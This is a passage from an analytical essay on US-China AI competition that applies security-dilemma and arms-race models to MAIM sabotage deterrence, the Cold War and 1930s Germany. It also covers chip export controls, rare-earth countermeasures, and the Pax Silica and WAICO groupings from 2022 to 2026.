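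Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's AI project threatens other countries whether its makers lose control of the AI or keep control and gain the power to dominate everyone else. Even a state with no hostile intent, seeking only its own security, would therefore have reason to stop the project. They think sabotage is easy enough that states are already close to a situation where they would stop each other's projects this way, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. To make this situation safer, they recommend telling rivals in advance which steps would bring which response, building data centres far from cities, and letting other countries see what happens inside them.

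Warning a rival early is better than surprising it, and deterrence can restrain a greedy state that reassurance would only encourage. But MAIM makes escalation more likely than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until an enemy has attacked, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds, when the rival may still be doing ordinary commercial research. If a state watches ten large AI projects a year and has a 5% chance of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm every year.

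The threat is also hard to make convincing. If B proves that it can break into A's data centre, A will fix the weakness. Fearon describes the same trade-off before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia refused to compromise because it underestimated the Japanese army, but Japan could not correct this by explaining how it planned to win, because doing so would have made victory less likely. A state that keeps its means of sabotage secret may likewise fail to deter its rival, and then have to use them.

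The ease of sabotage that supports the proposal also gives each side a reason to attack first. In a related model, Fearon shows that peace holds only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting would be at least as large as the advantage of striking first. If A would win 70% of the time when it strikes first and 30% when B does, those losses must equal at least 40% of the value of the prize. Bombing a data centre might start a war with far greater losses than that, but with a cyberattack that nobody can trace, the losses would be very small. Retaliation could restore the balance, but only if the victim knows whom to punish and both sides stop there. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the steps of escalation beforehand, but a victim that has just lost its most valuable AI project may not keep to them.

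Secret sabotage would also make ordinary accidents dangerous. Large training runs fail because of faulty chips and software errors. Under MAIM, each time a run failed, B's engineers would have to consider whether A had sabotaged it, and A would have no easy way to prove that it hadn't.

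## When aims do conflict: greedy states and domestic interests

Frightened states may get into a crisis unintentionally, but it is harder to explain why they would stay rivals for decades. The political scientist Randall Schweller made this argument in a 1996 article, *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias*. He objected that theories in which every state seeks only security describe a world of police officers without robbers, and so cannot explain what the officers fear.

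### Why security can be shared

Schweller argued that two states can both be secure, although only one can own a given province or rank first. If neither wants what the other has, some arrangement should satisfy both, and they have good reason to look for it. A long rivalry therefore suggests that at least one side wants something besides security.

An example with invented figures shows how strong this inference can be. Suppose that 80% of new rivalries are between two security seekers and 20% involve a greedy state. Each year, a rivalry between security seekers has a 10% chance of ending, while one that involves a greedy state has a 2% chance. After 20 years, 12% of the rivalries between security seekers remain, compared with 67% of those that involve a greedy state, so 58% of the surviving rivalries involve a greedy state.

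Schweller allowed that even security seekers may have to compete if attack has a large advantage and looks just like defence. Suppose A feels safe only if its forces are at least r times as large as B's, and B feels safe only if its forces are at least s times as large as A's. Both can feel safe at once only if r × s is no more than 1. When defence is strong, each might need just 0.8 times the other's forces, so any ratio of A's forces to B's between 0.8 and 1.25 satisfies both. When attack is strong and each needs 1.2 times the other's forces, no ratio satisfies both. Jervis points out that two such states could sincerely agree to give up expansion and still find no settlement that made both feel safe.

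The length of a rivalry is then much weaker evidence that a greedy state is involved. If two security seekers have only a 3% chance each year of ending their rivalry, 54% of such rivalries last at least 20 years, and only 23% of all rivalries that long involve a greedy state.

This exception could well cover AI, since outsiders can rarely tell what a data centre is for and experts disagree about whether AI favours attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's conflict trap also complicates Schweller's argument, because a single misread action can start a lasting conflict between two security seekers. His argument is a good reason to suspect greed in a long rivalry, but it can't prove that greed is present in any particular case.

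### Dominance as a way to be safe

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues that even states that only want to survive will try to dominate their rivals. No authority protects them, every great power has some ability to attack, and none can be certain what the others intend, let alone what they will want in 20 years. He concludes that a state is safest when it is much stronger than all the others. A great power should therefore take good opportunities to gain power relative to its rivals until it dominates its own region, and then stop any other state from dominating another region.

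Under the definition used here, this is not hostile intent, because the state wants to weaken its rivals only to be safe. But the distinction depends on what the state would do if it were secure, and Mearsheimer thinks great powers are almost never secure. The state would treat its neighbours as a greedy state would, and they could not stop it by offering reassurance.

Some governments have thought this way. Jervis quotes a minister to the Russian empress Catherine the Great, who said, "That which stops growing begins to rot." In 1920 a US Navy board declared that a nation must either advance or fall back. Jervis calls a security dilemma "deep" when both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but rising rivals, new technology or their own demanding idea of safety prevent that bargain.

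Mearsheimer's argument is weakest where it moves from uncertainty to dominance. A state can't be certain of its rival's motives whether the chance that the rival is greedy is 2% or 40%, but the two cases call for different policies. Mearsheimer could answer that a great power risks its survival by trusting the wrong rival. If the loss from misplaced trust in the earlier stag hunt rises from 1 to 20, the most doubt a state can have and still cooperate falls from 33% to about 2%, so almost any doubt rules out cooperation. His theory therefore fits best where one mistake could be fatal. A nuclear-armed state that can retaliate after any attack is in less danger.

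### Racing over a real dispute

Some models of arms races include no doubt about a rival's intentions. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000) models the hawks' view of such races, three years after his model of the spiral. Two states have directly opposed aims, and each knows what the other wants. Arlt's *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (2018) describes the model's steps. State A makes a demand, which state B accepts or rejects. Both then decide how much to arm, A makes another offer, and either state can attack.

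Suppose A and B each hold half of a disputed territory. Each would win a war half the time, and war would cost each of them 10% of the territory's value. Both would rather accept any division that gives A between 40% and 60% than fight, so the existing division holds. Then suppose A can afford a build-up that B can't match, which would raise A's chance of winning to 75%. After the build-up, the divisions that both prefer to war are those that give A between 65% and 85%. A would rather fight than keep only half, and B would let A have up to 85% to avoid a war.

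If B knows that A can afford the build-up, the two settle in advance and save most of the expense. A race happens when B isn't sure. Suppose A demands 75% and threatens to arm if B refuses. Leaving aside the cost of weapons, B keeps 25% if it gives in. If it refuses, it ends up with 15% if A can afford the build-up and 50% if A is bluffing. B should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance that A can afford the build-up is below 71%. If B refuses and A wasn't bluffing, A arms, and B concedes once it sees how strong A has become.

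Both states in this model are greedy, since each would take more if it could, yet their race never leads to war. Kydd concluded that the model supports two common criticisms of arms control: agreements are hardest to reach when states need them most, and a race can make war less likely by showing which state is stronger.

This peaceful ending depends on assuming that the states can divide the territory however they like, that each can see what the other has built, and that neither gains by striking first. Arlt contrasts Kydd's model with a 2005 model by Branislav Slantchev, in which two states want something they can't divide and one doesn't know how much the other values it. There, a build-up may make one side back down or may end in war. AI capabilities are harder to see than battleships, so an AI race might do less to settle a dispute than Kydd's model suggests.

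Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, removes the doubt about money as well. Two identical states know everything about each other, and their weapons accumulate from one round to the next. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many weapons as the defender. Both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit before the other responded. They stop at the first whole number above

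1/(m − 1).

If an attacker needs three times as many weapons as the defender to succeed, each state stops at 1 unit. At 1.5 times, each stops at 3 units, and at 1.1 times, each stops at 11. If equal numbers are enough, they never stop. In this version neither state ever attacks, so both pay for weapons that only deter the other. In a version where the outcome of war is less certain, they may fight at the start if building up to a safe level would cost too much.

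Fearon developed the argument in a 2018 article, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, in which states again arm even though they know each other's type. These models show that an arms race can happen without mistrust, but not that it can happen without hostile intent. In the 2011 model, states would have no reason to arm if neither could gain from conquest.

But that gain need not come from greed. In a 1993 model by Robert Powell, which Arlt also describes, a state that defeats its rival never has to pay for defence again, so states spend more on weapons the more they care about the future. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, caring about the future helps states cooperate.

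### Germany in the 1930s

Germany under Adolf Hitler is the clearest case of hostile aims. In February 1933, days after taking office, he told his generals that Germany might use its new power to conquer living space in the east. In a 1936 memorandum, he required the army and the economy to be ready for war within four years. In November 1937, according to notes by his military adjutant, Friedrich Hossbach, he told senior officials that Germany would have to meet its need for space by force, by 1943 to 1945 at the latest.

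His public actions were ambiguous for longer. The Treaty of Versailles had limited the German army to 100,000 men, so even a frightened government would probably have wanted to rearm. Hitler brought back conscription in 1935, sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, annexed Austria in 1938 and took the German-speaking border areas of Czechoslovakia later that year. He could present each step as correcting an unfair treaty or uniting Germans. In March 1939 he occupied Prague. Most people there were Czechs, and their country had already lost its border defences, so he could no longer use either excuse. By the end of the month, Britain had promised to help Poland if Germany attacked it.

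Concessions had given Hitler much of what he said he wanted without reducing his demands. Jervis notes that Nazi Germany was willing to risk its own survival for a chance to remake the world to fit its values, which a state that put safety first would not do. Hitler expected his rivals' rearmament to overtake Germany's, and he feared that he would then lose his chance to conquer. A similar fear before 1914 left Moltke's motive in doubt, so the Hossbach notes and the occupation of Prague are better evidence of Hitler's motive than his worry about time.

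People who favour a hard line on China often draw on this history. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, compare a possible AI treaty with Versailles, which Germany violated without serious consequences. They think American and Chinese aims for the world order fundamentally conflict. In their view, China wants limits on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat, while the United States would obey the rules.

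The Versailles precedent is a good reason to distrust agreements that nobody enforces, but it can't show that China resembles Nazi Germany, which is the point in dispute. Greedy and frightened countries alike have reason to want limits on the leader when they are behind. Dodge and Hochberg treat China's calls for cooperation as a cover for hostile plans, but they would be unlikely to find a refusal more reassuring.

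### The Cold War

The Cold War is a more mixed case. Jervis argued that if it was a security dilemma, the archives should show that both governments mainly wanted to defend themselves, regretted the conflict and were open to ways of easing it. They should also show that both passed up chances to expand unless their own safety was at stake, but that each still suspected the other's friendly gestures were a trick. Fear of being exploited should turn out to have been a bigger obstacle to settling disputes than the disputes themselves.

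The Soviet Union met few of these criteria. Stalin put pressure on Iran and Turkey, and in 1950 he approved North Korea's invasion of the South, but only once he was convinced that the United States would not resist. He also needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, so better relations would have threatened his rule. Later Soviet leaders believed that communism would inevitably spread and that they had a duty to help it. In Vienna in 1961, Khrushchev told Kennedy that conflict would be inevitable if the United States insisted on confining communism to countries that already had it.

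American leaders come closer to the criteria. They would gladly have kept the world as it was, but they didn't think this was possible. The first official statement of American aims in the Cold War, from 1948, called for reducing Soviet power and influence, and the government pursued this partly through covert action. Jervis writes that "it was fear that motivated the United States to seek gains". The Soviet Union could hardly have distinguished these policies from ones driven by greed.

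Jervis concluded that the Cold War had elements of a security dilemma, but that its root was "at best" a clash of social systems in which mutual security was impossible. Soviet leaders wanted more but wouldn't risk what they already had. The Soviet documents available when he wrote revealed no serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

The arms race fits the security dilemma better than the wider conflict does. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union could retaliate after any American first strike. Jervis argues that from then on, leaders on both sides feared falling behind more than they hoped to gain from being ahead. The Soviet army in Europe was large and organized to attack, so the United States expanded its nuclear options, which threatened the Soviet Union. A more defensive Soviet army would have made both sides safer, as Mikhail Gorbachev later recognized.

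Hostile aims therefore seem to explain why the Cold War happened, though fear explains much of the harm it did. This supports Schweller more than it supports the spiral model, but only to a limited extent, because Jervis warns that even complete archives might not show how the Soviet Union would have responded to a gentler American policy.

### People who gain from a race

Some escalation comes from domestic politics rather than from fear of a rival or hostility towards it. Jervis discusses the view that domestic politics drove both superpowers. On one account, President Harry Truman exaggerated the Soviet threat to persuade the public that a wartime ally had become an enemy, and leaders then found it politically dangerous to reduce tensions. The Soviet army kept its offensive posture partly because few civilian leaders knew much about it and Leonid Brezhnev, Soviet leader from 1964 to 1982,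 avoided challenging the generals.

The stag hunt shows how little domestic pressure this may require. Suppose a government gains an extra d from escalating, in votes, donations or support from the armed forces. With the earlier payoffs, the highest level of mistrust at which it can hold back falls from 33% to

(0.5 − d) / 1.5.

If d is 0.2, the limit is 20%. If d is more than 0.5, the government escalates even if it trusts its rival completely. Mutual restraint would still be better for the country as a whole, but not for the people making the decision.

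AI companies have a stake in the idea of a race with China. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data while American companies could not train on copyrighted material. A rule allowing such training would also have protected OpenAI from lawsuits. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay critical of chip export controls, reports that Anthropic argued for strict controls on chip exports to China in a submission that same March. Such controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

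In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million. The group promised to oppose policies it said would help China overtake the United States in AI.

Dodge and Hochberg's article is an example from 2026. They write that "going as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way for the United States to keep its technical lead, and they want the government to promote American and allied industry. Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies. (They also disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the article's section on the current state of AI.)

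A financial interest doesn't prove that someone is insincere. In 2017, before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Cairo Review contrasts that warning with his later support for winning the race. His company's interests changed in between, but so did the technology and China's ability to compete, and either could explain the shift.

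Industry also has reasons both to support and to oppose the rivalry. Export controls cost chip designers and toolmakers sales in China, and The Cairo Review puts the damage across the industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. If commercial pressure alone had decided American policy, Nvidia could reasonably have expected looser rules. The evidence shows who benefits from talk of a race, but not how far their lobbying has changed government policy. Lobbyists also need a rival that voters and officials already find threatening, so domestic interests probably do more to prolong a rivalry than to start one.

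### Telling fear from greed

The choice between firmness and reassurance depends on the kind of rival a government faces. Glaser explains in *Fear Factor* (2024) that if China and Russia are greedy, the standard advice to the United States is to strengthen its military advantages, show resolve and use economic and political policies to weaken both countries.

The following observations would help to separate a frightened state from a greedy one:

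| What to look for | A frightened state | A greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival gives up a real military advantage | Slows its own build-up | Keeps building or demands more |
| A weak neighbour that poses no threat becomes easy to coerce | Leaves it alone | Takes the opportunity |
| It can protect itself equally well with less threatening forces | Chooses them, even at some extra cost | Prefers forces that can also attack |
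| It negotiates limits on weapons or AI | Accepts limits that leave both sides safe | Seeks limits that leave its rival exposed |
| Its leaders talk in private | They worry about attack and regret the rivalry | They discuss what they could gain |

The table omits large build-ups because both greedy states and security seekers have reason to arm. A large build-up can even lead observers to mistake a security seeker for a greedy state. In one version of Fearon's model, a security seeker facing a greedy state arms more, on average, than the greedy state does. The security seeker needs weapons to deter an attack, while the greedy state has little use for a large army if it can't gain anything with it.

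Suppose an observer thinks there is a 25% chance that a state is greedy rather than frightened. If 90% of frightened states and 95% of greedy ones would build large AI data centres, seeing the state build them raises the observer's estimate only to 26%. If 4% of frightened states and 40% of greedy ones would coerce a harmless neighbour, seeing the state do so raises the estimate from 25% to 77%.

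Such revealing acts are uncommon, and even they can mislead. The Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe partly out of fear of the West, but the countries it controlled could reasonably see this as conquest. Successful deterrence also makes a rival's motives harder to read, because a greedy state that expects resistance may act just like one that never wanted to expand. Jervis notes that Stalin held back mainly when he expected a strong Western response.

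## The United States and China: chip controls and rival AI groupings, 2022 to 2026

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States was abandoning its old policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. It now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, he said. On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of leading AI chips and the equipment for making them.

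The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a narrower official reason, which was to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". A government that wants to keep certain chips from an army can say when it has done enough, but one that wants the largest possible lead always has a reason to do more. Either aim could come from fear of what China would do with the chips. But Chinese officials who had heard Sullivan could reasonably conclude that the United States was targeting their country's technological progress as a whole.

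American officials could answer that the distinction means little if private Chinese companies supply the army, as Kot's figures suggest many do. Before the controls, the Chinese government's 2015 plan, "Made in China 2025", had also called for Chinese companies to replace foreign suppliers in chips and other advanced industries.

### Closing the gaps

Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits by designing chips for China that exchanged data with each other slowly enough to remain legal to sell. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the connection-speed test with one based on computing power per unit of chip area. The new rules also covered more chipmaking equipment and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries. The stated purpose, quoted in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), was to "close loopholes"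 and keep the controls effective.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 organizations to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips, and 24 types of chipmaking equipment. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the goal was to limit China's ability to produce its own advanced technologies that threatened American security, according to RCR Wireless' *US further limits China's chip advancements* (2024). The United States was now openly trying to slow the growth of China's chip industry, although it still gave military modernization as the reason.

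China's commerce ministry called the measures economic coercion and accused Washington of "overstretching" the idea of national security (People's Daily Online, *China firmly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control measures*, 2024). The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. It had required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023.

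The Biden administration's last big step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided the world into three tiers for access to AI chips. Close allies were in the top tier, and China and other rivals were in the bottom one. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore were in the middle and objected to the idea of staying at least a generation behind, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

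That was good news for the middle tier but not for China. The same month, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading Chinese AI chips, could violate American export law. Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports Beijing's reply that anyone who helped carry out the measure could be breaking Chinese law. A company in a third country could face penalties from one government for obeying the other.

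### Rare earths and a truce

China's strongest countermeasure was its control over rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors, missiles and many industrial machines. On 4 April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. It cited national security and its non-proliferation obligations, but it acted two days after Trump announced steep tariffs on Chinese goods.

By September the two governments had lowered their tariffs and were holding talks. On 29 September the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) explains that the restrictions had previously covered only companies named on the list. The rule added listed owners' shares together, so it covered a company owned 30% by one listed company and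 20% by another. The stated aim was to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries.

Ten days later China greatly widened its rare-earth controls. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The rule copied a feature of American chip controls, which also cover some foreign products made with American technology. China's commerce ministry said that foreign buyers had been passing the materials on for military use. Within days it also complained that the United States had imposed a string of new restrictions since the September talks. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

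The confrontation ended after three weeks, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026. On 24 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) sets out the terms. The Commerce Department extended its suspension in early November, and China announced a matching extension on 9 November. Neither side gave much explanation, but the two governments were negotiating a longer deal, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

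### Chips to buy, chips to rent

Trump loosened the controls on China itself in December 2025. He said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 was more powerful than anything Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China since 2023, though well behind its newest chips. Trump said the sales would support American jobs and taxpayers while protecting national security.

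A government trying to cripple China probably would not have made this offer, but the offer was not necessarily friendly. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, had said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Two weeks later Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in another of its chips, then discouraged companies from buying it. Copeland's point about trade expectations is that each purchase makes a buyer more dependent on a seller it expects to cut it off one day.

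By 2026 the United States was also worried that Chinese companies could use advanced chips without importing them, for example by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule that requires suppliers anywhere to get a licence before sending advanced chips to some data centres. It applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence, according to the National Law Review (2026).

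A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 330 of the later B200s. The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, so the rule affects fairly small rentals as well as the training of leading models. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

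The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely smuggling routes. It exempts American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the UAE faces a separate licence requirement. The document containing the new rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, replacing one set of worldwide restrictions with another.

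The rule's stated aim was to prevent "certain foreign actors" from using American computing power to threaten American security. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning it applied American law to other countries' dealings with China. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for talks. It said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen that week.

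### Pax Silica and its members

Four days after Trump allowed the H200 sales, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a grouping to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit their position, and that it did not want to isolate any country.

Published counts of Pax Silica's members vary, mostly because they refer to different dates. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries that signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar, the UAE, India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway had joined by May 2026, bringing the total to 14.

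Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the project, announced nine new parties at a summit in Washington in June, for a total of 22. More signed later that week. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the department's own list named ten new countries, which brought the total to 24. Italy became the 25th in July. The figure of 26 that appeared in November probably adds the European Union, for which the European Commission had signed in June. Another figure, 35, refers to the countries behind a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which favours growth over strict AI regulation.

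Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML respectively, have an uncertain position in the grouping. Taiwan takes part but has not signed. Helberg named the Netherlands among the new parties in June, but it does not seem to be included in the total of 24.

### WAICO and its members

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organization at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Asharq Al-Awsat reported at the time. Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit in South Korea that November. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. The other founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan.

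China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body that promotes cooperation and the safe and fair development of AI "for the benefit of all humanity". Xi presented it as an answer to poorer countries' calls for a larger part in AI. The original 29 signatories included no EU country and no member of the G7 group of rich democracies, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November a Chinese spokesman put the total at 38 and said more would be welcome.

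### What the groupings can make members do

Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the Pax Silica Declaration as a non-binding declaration of intent that adds no new chip policy to what Washington was already doing. WAICO has a firmer legal basis because it is established by a treaty that members must approve domestically. China was the first to do so, in November 2026, and Russia's acceptance took effect later that month. But the functions listed in Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), a Russian account of the agreement, are modest and would not oblige a country to sell or withhold chips. Members share experience and technology, coordinate national strategies, and run joint research and education projects.

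National law has far more force than either agreement. A data centre in Malaysia must take account of American export controls even though Malaysia never joined Pax Silica. Joining doesn't exempt a country either. Singapore, the UAE and Israel signed a new Pax Silica declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day's chip rule required licences for many exports to Singapore and the UAE and disrupted chip designers based in Israel, which can't qualify for one of the rule's two forms of approval.

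Pax Silica is a weaker club than its critics or supporters suggest. Nordhaus's first condition for a successful club was something worth sharing, and members get access to investment projects and help buying American AI products, but no guaranteed supply of chips. Beijing may well still see the export controls and the grouping as parts of one system, since the US government runs both and the declarations commit members to work together on protecting sensitive technology.

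The network of AI safety institutes is another group without China. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Members compare methods for testing advanced models and run joint exercises, but the network has no power to regulate. China announced its own counterpart to the institutes in February 2025. In late 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with a reference to measurement and evaluation. Seven of the ten founding members later signed the Pax Silica Declaration. This overlap makes it harder for Chinese officials to dismiss the suspicion that the safety work serves the rivalry with China, especially since outsiders can't see what members learn from testing each other's models, though the overlap doesn't prove the suspicion correct.

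### Choosing a side

A month after WAICO's founding, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries behind the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft warned that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese projects, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Members of the American project would share investment opportunities that countries joining WAICO would lose (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*).

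Only Kazakhstan belonged to both groups at the time. It had joined Pax Silica in June, when Helberg announced plans for a joint economic zone in the country to protect mineral supplies. Three weeks later its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and its president praised China's leadership. Kazakhstan has minerals that both sides want, so the contest gave it more options for a while, much as Snyder would expect of a neutral state that two blocs want to recruit.

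China also lobbied South-East Asian governments heavily and offered them "exclusive privileges" for supporting WAICO, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026). Even if WAICO is open to every country, such privileges would still be a benefit that only members get. But nobody has reported that China demanded that members leave Pax Silica.

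On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. According to the text in Tulsa Today, they agreed to protect the ports, networks and power supplies that AI depends on, as well as technologies that could give "hostile actors" a military advantage or "undue economic leverage". They also planned five working groups. The declaration doesn't mention China, and most of what it proposes is defensive. But "undue economic leverage" is broad enough to include ordinary commercial success, if a Chinese company did well enough in an important market.

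Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded the next day that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed drawing ideological lines or forming closed and exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026). The ideological charge doesn't fit the signatories very well, since Qatar and the UAE are monarchies and the declaration doesn't mention democracy. The complaint about exclusion is stronger, given the draft letter.

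The declaration uses "super intelligence" where most people would say "artificial intelligence". Washington now uses the term for AI in general, and a footnote explains that some participants use it this way. In much of the AI literature, including Katzke and Futerman's work on an AI race, superintelligence means AI far beyond today's systems. A Chinese analyst who missed the footnote could think that ten governments had agreed to protect the supply chain for a technology that might decide the balance of power. In the formal models, that belief raises the first-move advantage and makes peace harder to keep.

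### Replies, plans and domestic interests

Some of these steps were responses to the rival's last one, but most also reflected older plans or domestic interests, so the sequence was not a pure spiral in which each side only reacts to the other.

| Step | Answer to the rival's last move? | Older plans | Domestic interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US controls, October 2022** | No single Chinese move explains the timing | Tightening since 2018 | Wide support in Congress, but lost sales for chip companies |
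| **US controls, 2023 and 2024** | Partly: they closed gaps that Chinese buyers were using | Extended the 2022 controls | Similar |
| **AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025** | No | Extended the controls to the whole world | Biden's officials issued it a week before he left office |
| **China's metals ban, December 2024** | Yes, one day later | Licences since 2023 | Little sign of any |
| **China's rare-earth licences, April 2025** | Yes, to tariffs | A general export control law from 2020 | Tighter state control of a valuable industry |
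| **Affiliates Rule, September 2025** | No clear trigger | Modelled on a Treasury sanctions rule | Pressure to enforce existing controls |
| **China's wider controls, October 2025** | Probably, ten days later | Too detailed to have been written in ten days | Similar to April |
| **Pax Silica, December 2025** | Partly, to the rare-earth controls | Supply-chain partnerships since 2018 | Business for American AI companies |
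| **WAICO, July 2026** | Not to Pax Silica, but possibly to chip controls | Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance | Prestige, and customers for Chinese AI |
| **Draft letter, August 2026** | Yes, to WAICO | None known | Competition from cheap Chinese models |
| **Remote-access rule, November 2026** | No | Lawyers had long expected it | A scandal involving Nvidia |

China's countermeasures tended to follow American actions within days, but the United States mostly added controls to close gaps in its earlier ones. When Nvidia redesigned its chips, the Commerce Department changed its test for which chips to restrict. Chinese companies then used subsidiaries and rented foreign chips, and the department wrote rules against both. The United States would probably have taken these steps even if China had never restricted gallium exports, because any government that decides to deny a technology to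 a determined buyer will keep finding new gaps to close.

That pattern is still consistent with a looser kind of spiral. Each new control gave China another reason to make its own chips and look for ways around the rules, and American officials then cited both as reasons for further controls. But the United States didn't have to grow more suspicious to keep adding controls, because its original goal of denying China advanced chips was reason enough.

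American and Chinese steps can fall close together by coincidence. Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers, on 18 October 2023, one day after the second round of American chip controls. He was speaking at a large international forum that China had spent months preparing, so the speech could hardly have been a reply to that particular rule. If each side took six important steps at random times over 50 months, there would be a better than even chance that at least one Chinese step came within a month after an American one.

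António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Li Qiang proposed WAICO more than four months before Pax Silica existed, so it can't simply have been a reply to Pax Silica. But it may have been a reply to American policy more broadly, since chip controls had been in force for almost three years by then. Xi criticized restrictions on chip exports when he launched it.

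Pax Silica has a similar history. The Atlantic Council traces it to two older strands of American policy, protecting technology through export controls and building supply chains with friendly countries. A minerals programme had existed since 2022. China's October 2025 controls probably made the project more urgent, because they showed the dependence that Pax Silica promised to reduce. The two organizations therefore grew out of separate plans. The clearest reaction came later, when the State Department drafted a letter that would make membership of the two incompatible.

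A provocation can also affect the timing of a government's action without changing its content. China must have prepared its October 2025 controls before the Affiliates Rule appeared. The remote-access rule had also long been in preparation, but it came out within weeks of a scandal at Nvidia over chips that a partner company in Singapore had allegedly diverted to China. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) links the scandal directly to the new rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, had resigned but was later reinstated.

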